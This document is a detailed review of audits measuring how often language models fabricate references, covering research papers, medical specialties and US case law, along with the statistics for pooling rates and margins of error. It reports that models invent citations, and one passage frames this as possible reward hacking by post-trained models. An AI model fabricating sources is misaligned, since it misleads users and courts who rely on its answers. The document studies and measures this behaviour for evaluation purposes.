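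The rates in the two tables, 11.4% for GPT-5-mini and 50.9% for the larger GPT-5, are not a fair comparison of the two models. The GPT-5 figure includes answers with the search setting on, and drops to 42.5% without them. GPT-5-mini gave so few references that most of its 3,555 probably came from the lists. If 3,030 of them did and none of those failed, all 406 failures were among the 525 references from memory, a rate of 77%. The true rate from memory could be much lower, but the published 11.4% is a poor measure of it.

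### How the request changes the rate

The wording of a request can change a model's measured rate several-fold. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models the same 144 research questions and changed only the instructions. When they asked Claude Sonnet for a paragraph with five references, their software confirmed 38.1% of the references as real. That share fell to 11.9% when they required papers from a particular span of recent years, and rose to 47.5% when they asked for a survey with eight references. For a small Qwen model, the survey request instead lowered the confirmed share from 9.0% to 2.0%. The software left many of the other references unresolved, so they cannot all be counted as fabricated. The researchers checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real.

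A broad request lets a model cite famous papers. In computer graphics, 352 of the references that Xu and colleagues confirmed, or 6.5%, were to the paper that introduced NeRF, a method for building 3D scenes from photographs. A request tied to a specific paper or passage gives the model fewer chances to do this. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked GPT-4o for the references of 10,000 specific papers. Only 40% to 50% of the 274,000 references the model gave existed, and about 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of their field. Topaz and colleagues, who used biomedical passages, found that 55.4% of answers were fabricated. These audits used different models and fields, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a narrower request.

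Including an example paper in the prompt can also lead a model to fabricate references. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence failed the check, and Xu and colleagues found that the model had assembled most of them from parts of the example.

The evidence is mixed on whether asking a model for more references makes it less accurate. Chen and colleagues asked nine small open models for 5, 10 or 15 references, and the share of correct titles fell in all nine as the number requested rose. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the share fell from 57.1% to 32.5%. The first two references in an answer were the most reliable, and accuracy dropped sharply at the third before levelling off. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. Their smallest request was already well past the third reference, where Chen and colleagues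 saw the drop, and most of their models were larger and may have memorized details of more papers on each subject.

Strict formatting rules affect which answers get counted. Xu and colleagues left malformed answers out of their rates, which hardly matters for Claude Sonnet 4 but matters a lot for ByteDance's UI-TARS. The 78.6% fabrication rate for UI-TARS covers only 11,090 of the 28,800 references requested. The rate for all 28,800 could be anywhere from 30% to 92%, depending on how many of the missing references would have been fabricated. A format that forbids explanations also leaves no room for a model's output to include a warning about uncertainty.

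When a model can decline to give a reference, its fabrication rate depends on whether the audit includes refusals in the total. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues. It fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models, but in 21.3% of the responses where it gave one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated a reference in 13.0% of all its responses but declined less than 3% of the time, so its rate was lower than Opus 4.8's when refusals are excluded.

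Xu, Naser and Topaz all reached the models through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model. A consumer app such as ChatGPT adds its developer's instructions and may search the web without being asked. None of the three audits ran the same requests through an app, so the size of the difference in fabrication rates is unknown. API settings vary as well. Topaz and colleagues tried two settings for temperature, which controls how random the output is, but used the default where a provider did not let them change it.

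Xu and colleagues sent each request between 4 and 12 times and counted a title every time it appeared. This lowers the fabrication rate, because real titles recur more often than invented ones. For DeepSeek, distinct titles accounted for an average of 42% of the valid references and 77% of the invalid ones. Counting each title once would raise DeepSeek's rate from 14% to roughly 23%, and GPT-5's from 51% to roughly 67%.

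### What models do when nobody asks for references

Naser also had the models explain the same topics, with prompts telling them not to cite specific papers, authors or references, and found no references in any of the 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that asking for references causes the fabrication and that models have no intrinsic tendency towards it. The experiment does not support this conclusion, because it shows only that the ten models followed the instruction. A proper control would not mention references at all.

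*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models on 900 questions about US case law, medicine and academic research. Three were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and nine had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. When the prompt gave no instruction about sources, an estimated 34.2% of the post-trained models' answers contained at least one fabricated citation. The share rose to 73.7% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It was about 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the increase.

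The models in this test fabricated citations without an instruction to cite, though the questions made this likely because they concerned particular works and a third of them had no real source to cite. Naboulsi also told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all 12 versions, the share of answers with any citation then fell from 67.7% to 31.9%.

Asking for references gives a model more opportunities to fabricate, but the request cannot be the only cause of fabrication, since the models Xu and colleagues tested fabricated at very different rates on the same requests.

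### Averages and margins of error

Suppose an auditor asks a model about ten topics and gets ten references each time. The ten answers contain 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 9 fabricated references. The pooled rate is 30%, because 30 of the 100 references are fabricated. The average of the ten answers' rates is also 30%, because each answer has ten references. But six of the ten answers, or 60%, contain at least one fabrication.

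Now suppose the model is allowed to give fewer references, and each of the three worst answers contains only two, both fabricated. The pooled rate falls to 10 out of 76, or 13%, because the bad answers contribute fewer references. The average per answer rises to 34%, because every reference in those three answers is now fabricated. The share of answers with a fabrication is still 60%. The pooled rate describes all the references the auditor collected, while the average per answer is closer to what a user can expect from a single request. Naboulsi's percentages are shares of answers with at least one fabrication, so they aren't comparable with either of these rates.

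Researchers face the same choice when they combine models. The pooled rate for Xu and colleagues is 50.3%, but the plain average of their 13 models is 53.2%, because two of the worst models gave the fewest usable references. The choice makes little difference for Topaz and colleagues, whose pooled rate is 55.4% and plain average is 54.7%.

The margin of error depends on how many independent pieces of evidence there are. If the 100 references in the original example were independent, the 95% margin would be

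1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.09

or 9 percentage points, giving a range of 21% to 39%. But references in the same answer share a topic, and a model may know one topic well and another hardly at all. When Chen and colleagues broke down one model's results by topic, the share of correct titles ran from near 0% to over 90%. Treating the ten answers as ten measurements gives a margin of 28 points and a range of 2% to 58%.

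Statisticians call the increase in variance the design effect. If each answer has *m* references and the correlation between references in the same answer is *ρ*, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

In the example, *ρ* is about 0.72 and the design effect is about 7.5, so the 100 references give as much information as about 13 independent ones. The auditor would learn far more by adding ten new topics than by adding ten more references on each existing topic.

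Published margins of error differ in whether they treat references from the same answer as independent. Naser's range for GPT-5-mini, 10.4% to 12.5%, matches the formula for independent references, so it is probably too narrow. Xu and colleagues give DeepSeek a margin of 1.65 percentage points, which matches a calculation that counts each answer once. Treating all 27,973 references as independent would give 0.4 points. Even the wider margin does not account for the similarity between repeated answers about the same area, and DeepSeek's rate varied from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the catch-all category for other computer science.

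Topaz and colleagues report an overall rate of 55.4%, with a range of 50.2% to 60.5%. They calculated the range by repeatedly resampling the 69 passages, keeping all the answers to each passage together. It is about eight times as wide as it would be if all 24,518 responses were independent.

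## Audits in medicine and psychology

Medicine has more audits of chatbot references than any other field. Typically, a few clinicians ask two or three chatbots ten or twenty questions from their own specialty and look up every reference by hand. Checking by hand makes the individual verdicts fairly reliable, but few of these audits cover more than several hundred references. The main exception is Topaz and colleagues' audit of 26 models.

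### The first audits

In 2023, Gravel and colleagues collected 59 references from ChatGPT's answers to medical questions and found that 41 (69%) did not exist. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) reports that most of these were composites that paired real researchers with a reputable journal. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) lists this audit with five others, one of them in geography. In the five medical audits, between 17% and 69% of references were fabricated. Across all six audits, 51% of 732 references were fabricated, but nearly half of the 732 came from one radiology study with a rate of 64%.

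For *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 30 short papers for general readers, on three themes in each of ten medical fields. Of the 115 references, 54 (47%) were fabricated, 53 were real but had a wrong detail, and 8 were correct. The prompt asked for each article's PMID (its number in the biomedical database PubMed), and more than 90% of the references had a wrong one. The researchers think accuracy might have been higher without this requirement. In the papers on healthcare disparities, 29 of 44 references were fabricated, compared with 25 of 71 for the other two themes.

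Chelli and colleagues tested three chatbots against 11 systematic reviews of shoulder tendon problems. A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet set criteria, so they gave the chatbots the same criteria and compared the results. Of the 109 studies in the reviews, GPT-3.5 found 13, GPT-4 found 15 and Google's Bard found none. Under their two-out-of-three rule, 55 of GPT-3.5's 139 references were fabricated (39.6%), as were 34 of GPT-4's 119 (28.6%) and 95 of Bard's 104 (91.3%). The paper's total of 471 references includes the 109 from the reviews, so only 362 came from chatbots. The researchers tried two versions of each request and kept the one that produced more references, which may have raised the fabrication rates if longer lists contain a larger share of fabrications.

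In psychology, Jordan MacDonald asked GPT-3.5 for 50 references in each of six subfields. Dolan reports that 32.3% of the 300 were fabricated, ranging from 3 of 50 in neuropsychology to 30 of 50 in the psychology of religion. Because MacDonald relied on the DOI test, the true rate could be higher or lower. MacDonald also said that almost every reference was fake or had a hallucinated element, which implies that the share of references with errors was far above 32.3%. Linardon and colleagues later used a sounder test for mental health topics.

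Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, proposed a standard scale for scoring errors in references. A reference gets two points for each error in the title, authors, journal or DOI, and one point each for a wrong date, a wrong link or being off topic, up to a maximum of 11. They asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten prompts. Bard gave no references. The median score was 11 for ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing, 7 for Perplexity, and 1 for Elicit and SciSpace, two tools built for finding research papers.

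These scores cannot be converted into fabrication rates, because a missing detail counts as an error. A real article cited by only its title and date would score at least 7. The number of title errors is the closest available count of fabrications. ChatGPT made 82 title errors in 100 references, while Elicit and SciSpace made none.

### Neurocritical care

Seifi and Seyfi ran one of the more careful recent audits, which tested references on intensive care for patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar conditions. On 10 March 2026, they asked the paid web versions of three chatbots for ten references on each of ten topics. They turned browsing off, requested work from 2020 or later and told the models not to invent anything. Two specialists scored all 300 references without knowing which model produced each one, and their scores agreed on 286.

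GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 had similar error rates, 69% and 73%, but GPT-5.3 fabricated 27 of its 100 references and Grok-4 fabricated 50. Most of GPT-5.3's errors were in references to real papers, and 25 were minor. DeepSeek-V3 had an error rate of 23%, with 8 fabricated references.

| Topic | GPT-5.3, fabricated of 10 | DeepSeek-V3, fabricated of 10 | Grok-4, fabricated of 10 | All models, fabricated of 30 | All models, any error of 30 |
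|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the brain with several methods | 6 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 22 |
| Bleeding around the brain and delayed loss of blood supply | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| Seizures that persist despite anaesthesia | 4 | 1 | 8 | 13 | 22 |
| Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| High pressure in the skull that resists treatment | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Concentrated salt and sugar solutions for brain swelling | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
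| Controlling body temperature | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Reversing blood thinners after a brain bleed | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Large strokes with severe swelling | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Blood pressure after a brain bleed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 17 |

Grok-4 fabricated no references on high pressure in the skull, the topic on which GPT-5.3 did worst, but it fabricated nine of ten on each of two other topics. The researchers made each request only once, so they could not tell whether a high count was due to the topic or to chance.

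Treating the ten topics as ten measurements gives a 95% range of 27% to 73% for Grok-4's fabrication rate, 10% to 44% for GPT-5.3's and 2% to 14% for DeepSeek-V3's. In their own analysis, Seifi and Seyfi also allowed for similarity within answers and found a clear difference between DeepSeek-V3 and each of the other models, but not between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4. The overall rate of 28.3% depends heavily on the choice of models. It would have been 17.5% without Grok-4 and 38.5% without DeepSeek-V3.

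Lacking both a DOI and a PMID was a weak sign that a reference was fabricated. Among fabricated references, 54% had neither, compared with 26% of the rest, but all eight of DeepSeek-V3's fabrications had at least one. The paper also reports three fabricated references with a correct identifier, which is puzzling because the paper defines a correct identifier as one that leads to a paper with the cited title and authors.

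### Rosacea, scabies and conjunctivitis

People often ask a chatbot a medical question first and for its sources afterwards. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, did the same with 20 questions posted on Quora about rosacea, a chronic skin disease. In December 2025, they put each question to the free web versions of the three chatbots, with web search off, and then asked for full citations for "the specific external references used".

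With search off, the chatbots had not consulted any external references, so the accurate reply was that there were none. Claude declined to give specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave some every time. The audit therefore has much less evidence about Claude, which gave 43 references, than about ChatGPT, which gave 152, or DeepSeek, which gave 103.

The paper reports fabrication rates for individual answers but no overall rate for each chatbot. The reported rates ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek. The paper does not say how many answers contained no fabrications, so the overall rates could be well below the middle of these ranges. Only one of Claude's answers contained fabricated references, at a rate of 12.5%. If that answer had eight references, Claude fabricated one of its 43 references, or about 2%.

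Three of the four researchers had run almost the same experiment a day or two earlier for *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* (2026). ChatGPT-5.2 again gave references for all 20 questions, but none was fabricated, even though the study's broader definition of fabrication included real works with two key details wrong. Web search might explain the difference, but neither study tested this. The scabies paper says only that the researchers kept the default settings, under which ChatGPT may search without being asked.

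The other scabies results are hard to use. The abstract highlights DeepSeek's higher fabrication rates, but Claude ranks worst in the statistical test, which covers only nine questions. The paper also gives no reference totals, so readers cannot calculate an overall rate.

The conjunctivitis audit reports totals, but they are small. In *AI in conjunctivitis research*, Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek once each for 30 references. ChatGPT gave 15 and DeepSeek gave 30, and each list included two fabricated references, for reported rates of 13% and 7%. With one fewer fabrication, ChatGPT's rate would also have been 7%. The paper also says that all 30 of DeepSeek's titles were correct, which conflicts with its count of two fabrications.

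### Orthopaedics and hypospadias

Two much larger orthopaedic audits found far lower fabrication rates. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) used prompts based on the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' treatment guidelines. Of 2,736 references, 195 (7.1%) were fabricated, but fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail. Only 8% of the requests produced an error-free list. In an earlier study of the hip fracture guideline, McCavitt and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o mini had fabricated 7.9% of 2,556 references. The two studies used different prompts, guidelines, accounts and browsing conditions, so the small difference in their rates is not evidence that the newer model fabricates less.

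Another orthopaedic audit, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), counted answers with bad references instead of individual references. GPT-5 got 159 of 203 exam questions right, and the researchers checked the references in all 44 wrong answers and 44 of the right ones. They found fabricated or misrepresented references in 22 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones, or 33% of the answers checked. Because the sample overrepresented wrong answers, the share for the whole exam would be lower, about 23% if the right answers they checked were typical.

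A study of hypospadias, a birth defect of the urethra, shows how vague citations can lower a fabrication rate. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations as fabricated, or 33%. Another 20 mentioned guidelines too generally to check. Counting only specific citations raises DeepSeek's rate to 68% (13 of 19) and ChatGPT-4o's from 15% to 42%, though the latter is based on only 12 citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 citations, but 34 were generic mentions of guidelines.

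All 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool, were verifiable. It was also the only tool without hallucinated citations in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) reports that, in answering 93 questions about stem cell research, ChatGPT-4o fabricated five articles and Grok 3 fabricated 15. Four of ChatGPT-4o's fabricated articles had a title but no journal or year, while most of Grok 3's also had an author, a journal and a year.

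### Which results can be compared

The table covers audits that counted references and reported how many they checked. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Audit | Model | Access | Task | References | Test for fabrication | Fabrication rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Chat app | Answer medical questions | 59 | Work not found | 69% | – |
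| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Chat app | Write 30 short papers | 115 | Work not found | 47% | 93% |
| MacDonald | GPT-3.5 | Chat app | List references in six subfields | 300 | DOI leads to no document | 32.3% | – |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Chat app | Find studies for 11 reviews | 139 | Two of title, first author and year wrong | 39.6% | – |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-4 | Chat app | Same | 119 | Same | 28.6% | – |
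| Chelli and colleagues | Bard | Chat app | Same | 104 | Same | 91.3% | – |
| Hasnain and colleagues | ChatGPT 4.0 | Chat app, search setting unstated | List 30 references | 15 | Title not found | 13% | – |
| Hasnain and colleagues | DeepSeek | Same | Same | 30 | Same | 7% | – |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3 | Chat app, search off | List ten references on each of ten topics | 100 | Work not found | 27% | 69% |
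| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3 | Same | Same | 100 | Same | 8% | 23% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Grok-4 | Same | Same | 100 | Same | 50% | 73% |
| Uçar and colleagues, rosacea | ChatGPT-5.2 | Chat app, search off | Give sources for 20 answers | 152 | Work not found | – | – |
| Uçar and colleagues, rosacea | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Same | Same | 103 | Same | – | – |
| Uçar and colleagues, rosacea | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same | Same | 43 | Same | About 2%, estimated | – |
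| McCavitt and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o mini | Chat app | Answer from a hip fracture guideline | 2,556 | Reported as fabricated | 7.9% | – |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | Chat app, default version | Answer from orthopaedic guidelines | 2,736 | Reported as fabricated | 7.1% | 51% |

Comparisons are safest between models in the same audit, because they received the same requests and the same checks. The three neurocritical care results can be compared this way, as can the three from Chelli and colleagues. The conjunctivitis results can be too, in principle, but the samples are too small to show whether the models differ.

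Comparisons across audits are much weaker, even for the same model. GPT-3.5's fabrication rate was 32%, 40%, 47% or 69%, depending on the audit. The two most similar audits, Gravel's and Bhattacharyya's, both checked references that came with written answers and counted a reference as fabricated if nobody could find the work, yet their rates differ by 22 percentage points. The tasks changed between 2023 and 2026, and the newest systems may have searched the web, so the fall in the table from 69% to 7% may not be due to better models alone.

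A result from one specialty is also a poor guide to medicine as a whole, because fabrication rates can differ widely even between topics within a specialty. Seifi and Seyfi found a rate of 11% across blood pressure, blood thinners and large strokes, but 47% across brain monitoring, persistent seizures and bleeding around the brain. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' audit, rates across ten fields ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, but those two rates are based on only 10 and 12 references, respectively.

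Without knowing whether search was enabled, readers cannot tell whether a low fabrication rate comes from accurate recall of the training data or from looking the references up, even if the sample is large.

### Where the range of 30% to 69% comes from

According to a Lancet audit of published papers, quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), earlier studies found that 30% to 69% of model-generated biomedical references were fabricated. The upper figure matches Gravel's count of 41 fabricated references out of 59. Even if those 59 references were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Walters and Wilder had already described 47% to 69% as typical, with the upper figure also coming from Gravel's study.

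The lower figure is close to Chelli and colleagues' 28.6% for GPT-4 and to the 31% in *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (2023), which found 192 fabrications among 610 references. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* (2023) reported a rate towards the upper end, finding that 66% of 115 references on migraine prevention were not real. The researchers had included drugs with no role in treating migraine as a control, and some of the fabricated references supported those drugs.

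GPT-3.5 alone covers nearly the whole range, with rates from 32% to 69% in the table. The range is therefore a reasonable summary of many early ChatGPT audits, but models can fall outside it. Bard's 91% is above it, and several results are below it. For example, *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research* (2023) found 13 fabrications among 86 journal references, or 15%. The newer rates for ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 are lower still, at 7% to 8%.

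Some of the early figures have also changed when cited later. Fiorillo's editorial gives Gravel's result as 69% of references in one passage and 48% of responses in another. Its abstract says that only 7% of AI-generated medical articles contain accurate references, but Bhattacharyya's 7% was the share of references that were accurate.

Topaz and colleagues' more recent average also falls within the old range, though their best model was far below it.

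## Audits in law

In the United States and other common-law countries, past court decisions are part of the law, and lawyers cite them as authority. A lawyer who cites a fabricated case is therefore asking a judge to apply law that does not exist. Checking for fabricated cases is harder than checking for invented papers because a case citation contains several separate claims and much of the record is in databases that charge for access. It is easier in one respect, because the other side in a dispute has a strong motive to look.

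### What a legal citation asserts

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, break down the citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Aves and Shah are the parties. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the second series of the Federal Reporter, a set of published decisions. Page 767, called the pincite, supports the lawyer's point. The brackets give the federal appeals court and the year. In the surrounding sentence, the lawyer also makes a claim about what the court held, which a reader can check only by reading the decision.

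Case reporters run to hundreds of volumes, so a made-up volume and page number can easily match a real decision. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that citation is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Checking only that the volume and page number match a real case would miss the error, just as checking only that a DOI link works can miss a fabricated article.

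Opposing lawyers look for weaknesses in a brief, and judges and their clerks read the cases before ruling. A journal's reviewers have no comparable stake in finding a false reference. But looking up a case can cost money. Although US court opinions are in the public domain, the federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a search. The main free alternative, CourtListener, is incomplete. When Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, CourtListener had no match for 2,854 (10%). Most of the unmatched citations used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, the two dominant commercial databases. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search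 on CanLII".

### Questions about real cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large legal audit, tested how accurately models answered questions about real decisions. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They wrote 14 kinds of question, from easy ones, such as which court decided a case, to hard ones, such as its central holding, and sent more than 800,000 queries to four models from 2023. On questions whose answers the researchers could look up, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2, the worst model, 88%.

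Those figures, often quoted as hallucination rates, do not measure how often models fabricate citations, because most of the questions did not ask for one. The questions that came closest asked for the citation of a named case, or for any case that a given decision cites. The models did best when asked whether a real case existed, partly because they tended to say yes about any case, including fake ones.

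For the hardest questions, the researchers had no answer key, so they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions, since contradictory answers cannot both be right. On central holdings, they found contradictions at least 63% of the time. This method misses any error that a model repeats, and later work by Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how many it missed. They used Westlaw to check one answer for each of 300 cases and found that only 42 answers were correct. The contradiction test had passed 115 of the 300, so at least 73 of those 115 were wrong.

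The error rate varied with several features of a case:

- **Court level.** Models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on district courts. Part of this gap comes from the questions. A citation to the U.S. Reports reveals that the Supreme Court decided the case, while a district court citation leaves 94 courts to choose from.
- **Jurisdiction.** Among the appeals courts, models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and also did well on the Second, Third and First. They did worse on circuits in the middle of the country, and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which surprised the researchers because lawyers generally consider it the most influential.
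- **Prominence.** Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by their place in the network of citations between cases. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile.
- **Age.** Models made the most errors on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969.

Most of the models also often answered questions with false premises, such as questions about dissents that no judge had written or the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled. Llama 2 usually rejected the premise, but often by denying that the real case or judge existed. People without a lawyer are especially exposed to these problems because they are less likely to spot a mistaken premise and often appear in the lower courts, where the models' answers were least accurate.

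### Commercial research tools

By early 2024, the large legal publishers were selling research tools that use retrieval. These tools search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two tools from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

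"Hallucination-Free?" tested legal research tools on 202 questions, written or collected for the study and registered in advance so that none could be chosen based on the tools' errors. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the law of a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. One false-premise question assumed that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached solar panels.

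The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer but cited nothing for its main claims. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, at rates between 17% and 33%. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the other two. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the lowest rate and 6 or 7 for the highest.

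Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions and hallucinated on at least 17%, so at least 42% of its complete answers contained hallucinations. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and about a fifth of its complete answers contained hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI was at some disadvantage because it searches guidance written by Thomson Reuters' editors instead of the cases themselves, though Magesh and colleagues point out that the company marketed it for general legal research.

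The vendors had made much stronger claims, which depended on a narrower meaning of "hallucination". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When it released a second version of its tool after the test, it said it was promising "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another had defined it as a plausible but completely false response.

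Magesh and colleagues replied that, under the narrow definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still count as free of hallucinations. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case decided by another judge. They argue that such errors are more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025 before that year began, which would break even the narrow promise.

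The broad definition is more useful for judging a research tool, because a lawyer needs the cited case to support the argument. But it combines fabricated cases with misread real ones, so the range of 17% to 33% cannot be compared with the fabrication rates from medicine. The questions may also have been harder than those in a typical day's research, and the tools have changed since. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test the Westlaw tool and agreed only after the researchers had released their first results.

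### Asking newer models to draft legal documents

A more recent audit by Liu and colleagues comes closer to measuring fabrication. They collected court filings that contained fabricated citations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees, lists the plaintiff's circumstances, and tells the model to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave 92 such prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then checked more than 8,000 case citations from the responses against CourtListener and Westlaw.

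About 25% of citations from GPT-3.5 were hallucinated, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, and the increase from GPT-4o was unlikely to be due to chance. A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reporter numbers belonged to different cases. The second criterion also catches metadata errors, such as a mistyped volume number for a real case, so the fabrication rates may be somewhat lower. The prompts may also be harder than average, because each one started from a filing in which a model had probably already failed.

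GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case had itself been cited more than 500 times. For one GPT-4o version, the median was 105. GPT-4o cited the least famous cases but had the lowest error rate, so even if citing little-known cases makes mistakes more likely, obscurity alone does not explain why GPT-5.1 did worse.

Newer models also put more citations into each document, which matters because a single fabricated case can get a lawyer into trouble. The audit averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13% chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-4o's error rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in the harder documents, which would lower both figures.

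### Agents that check legal citations

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark for software that checks citations. It has 1,300 short passages. 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers put five kinds of errors into half of these. The other 300 are model-written summaries of holdings from *Large Legal Fictions*. The researchers tested several models as agents that could search CourtListener and the web and read decisions before giving a verdict. The table shows the share of each kind of error that three of the agents caught.

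| Error | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | A real citation becomes "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and numbers belong to different cases | "Cinel v. Connick" becomes "Boone v. Vinson" | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | "Carveouts" becomes "exclusions" | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
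| Misstated holding | "These rules" becomes "Any private policies" | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

Wrong page references were the hardest to catch, mainly because of missing data. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions, and for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis have them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. An agent may therefore find the right passage but be unable to tell which page it is on. The false pages also fall within the correct decision, so nothing else about the citation looks wrong. Claude Code's 3.6% is consistent with the tool's overall detection rate of 62.8%, although the 14-point margin the paper gives for it suggests a possible misprint.

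A misstated holding is more serious than a wrong page number because it can change the outcome of a case. GPT-5 missed about one in six misstated holdings, and the other two agents missed more than a third.

The perfect scores for nonexistent cases are probably inflated. The researchers invented the reporters in these citations, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. A language model is more likely to name a real reporter. The citation's numbers may then lead to a different decision, and the checker has to compare the case names. GPT-5 and Gemini also caught every mismatch of this kind, but the researchers created those by swapping details between real cases. The benchmark includes no wholly invented cases with believable numbers.

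False alarms were common. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error, compared with 76% for Claude Code. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were faulty, and in careful briefs with fewer errors, a smaller share of flagged passages would contain one. Gaps in CourtListener caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Gemini flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. GPT-5 cleared one of the 132, a 2006 decision with only a Westlaw number, after a web search found another court document that cited it.

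Some apparent false alarms were real mistakes by people. Liu and colleagues found 17 mistakes in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and a citation to volume 216 instead of volume 276. They also point to a 2009 court document that discusses a made-up citation.

### Court filings as a second source of data

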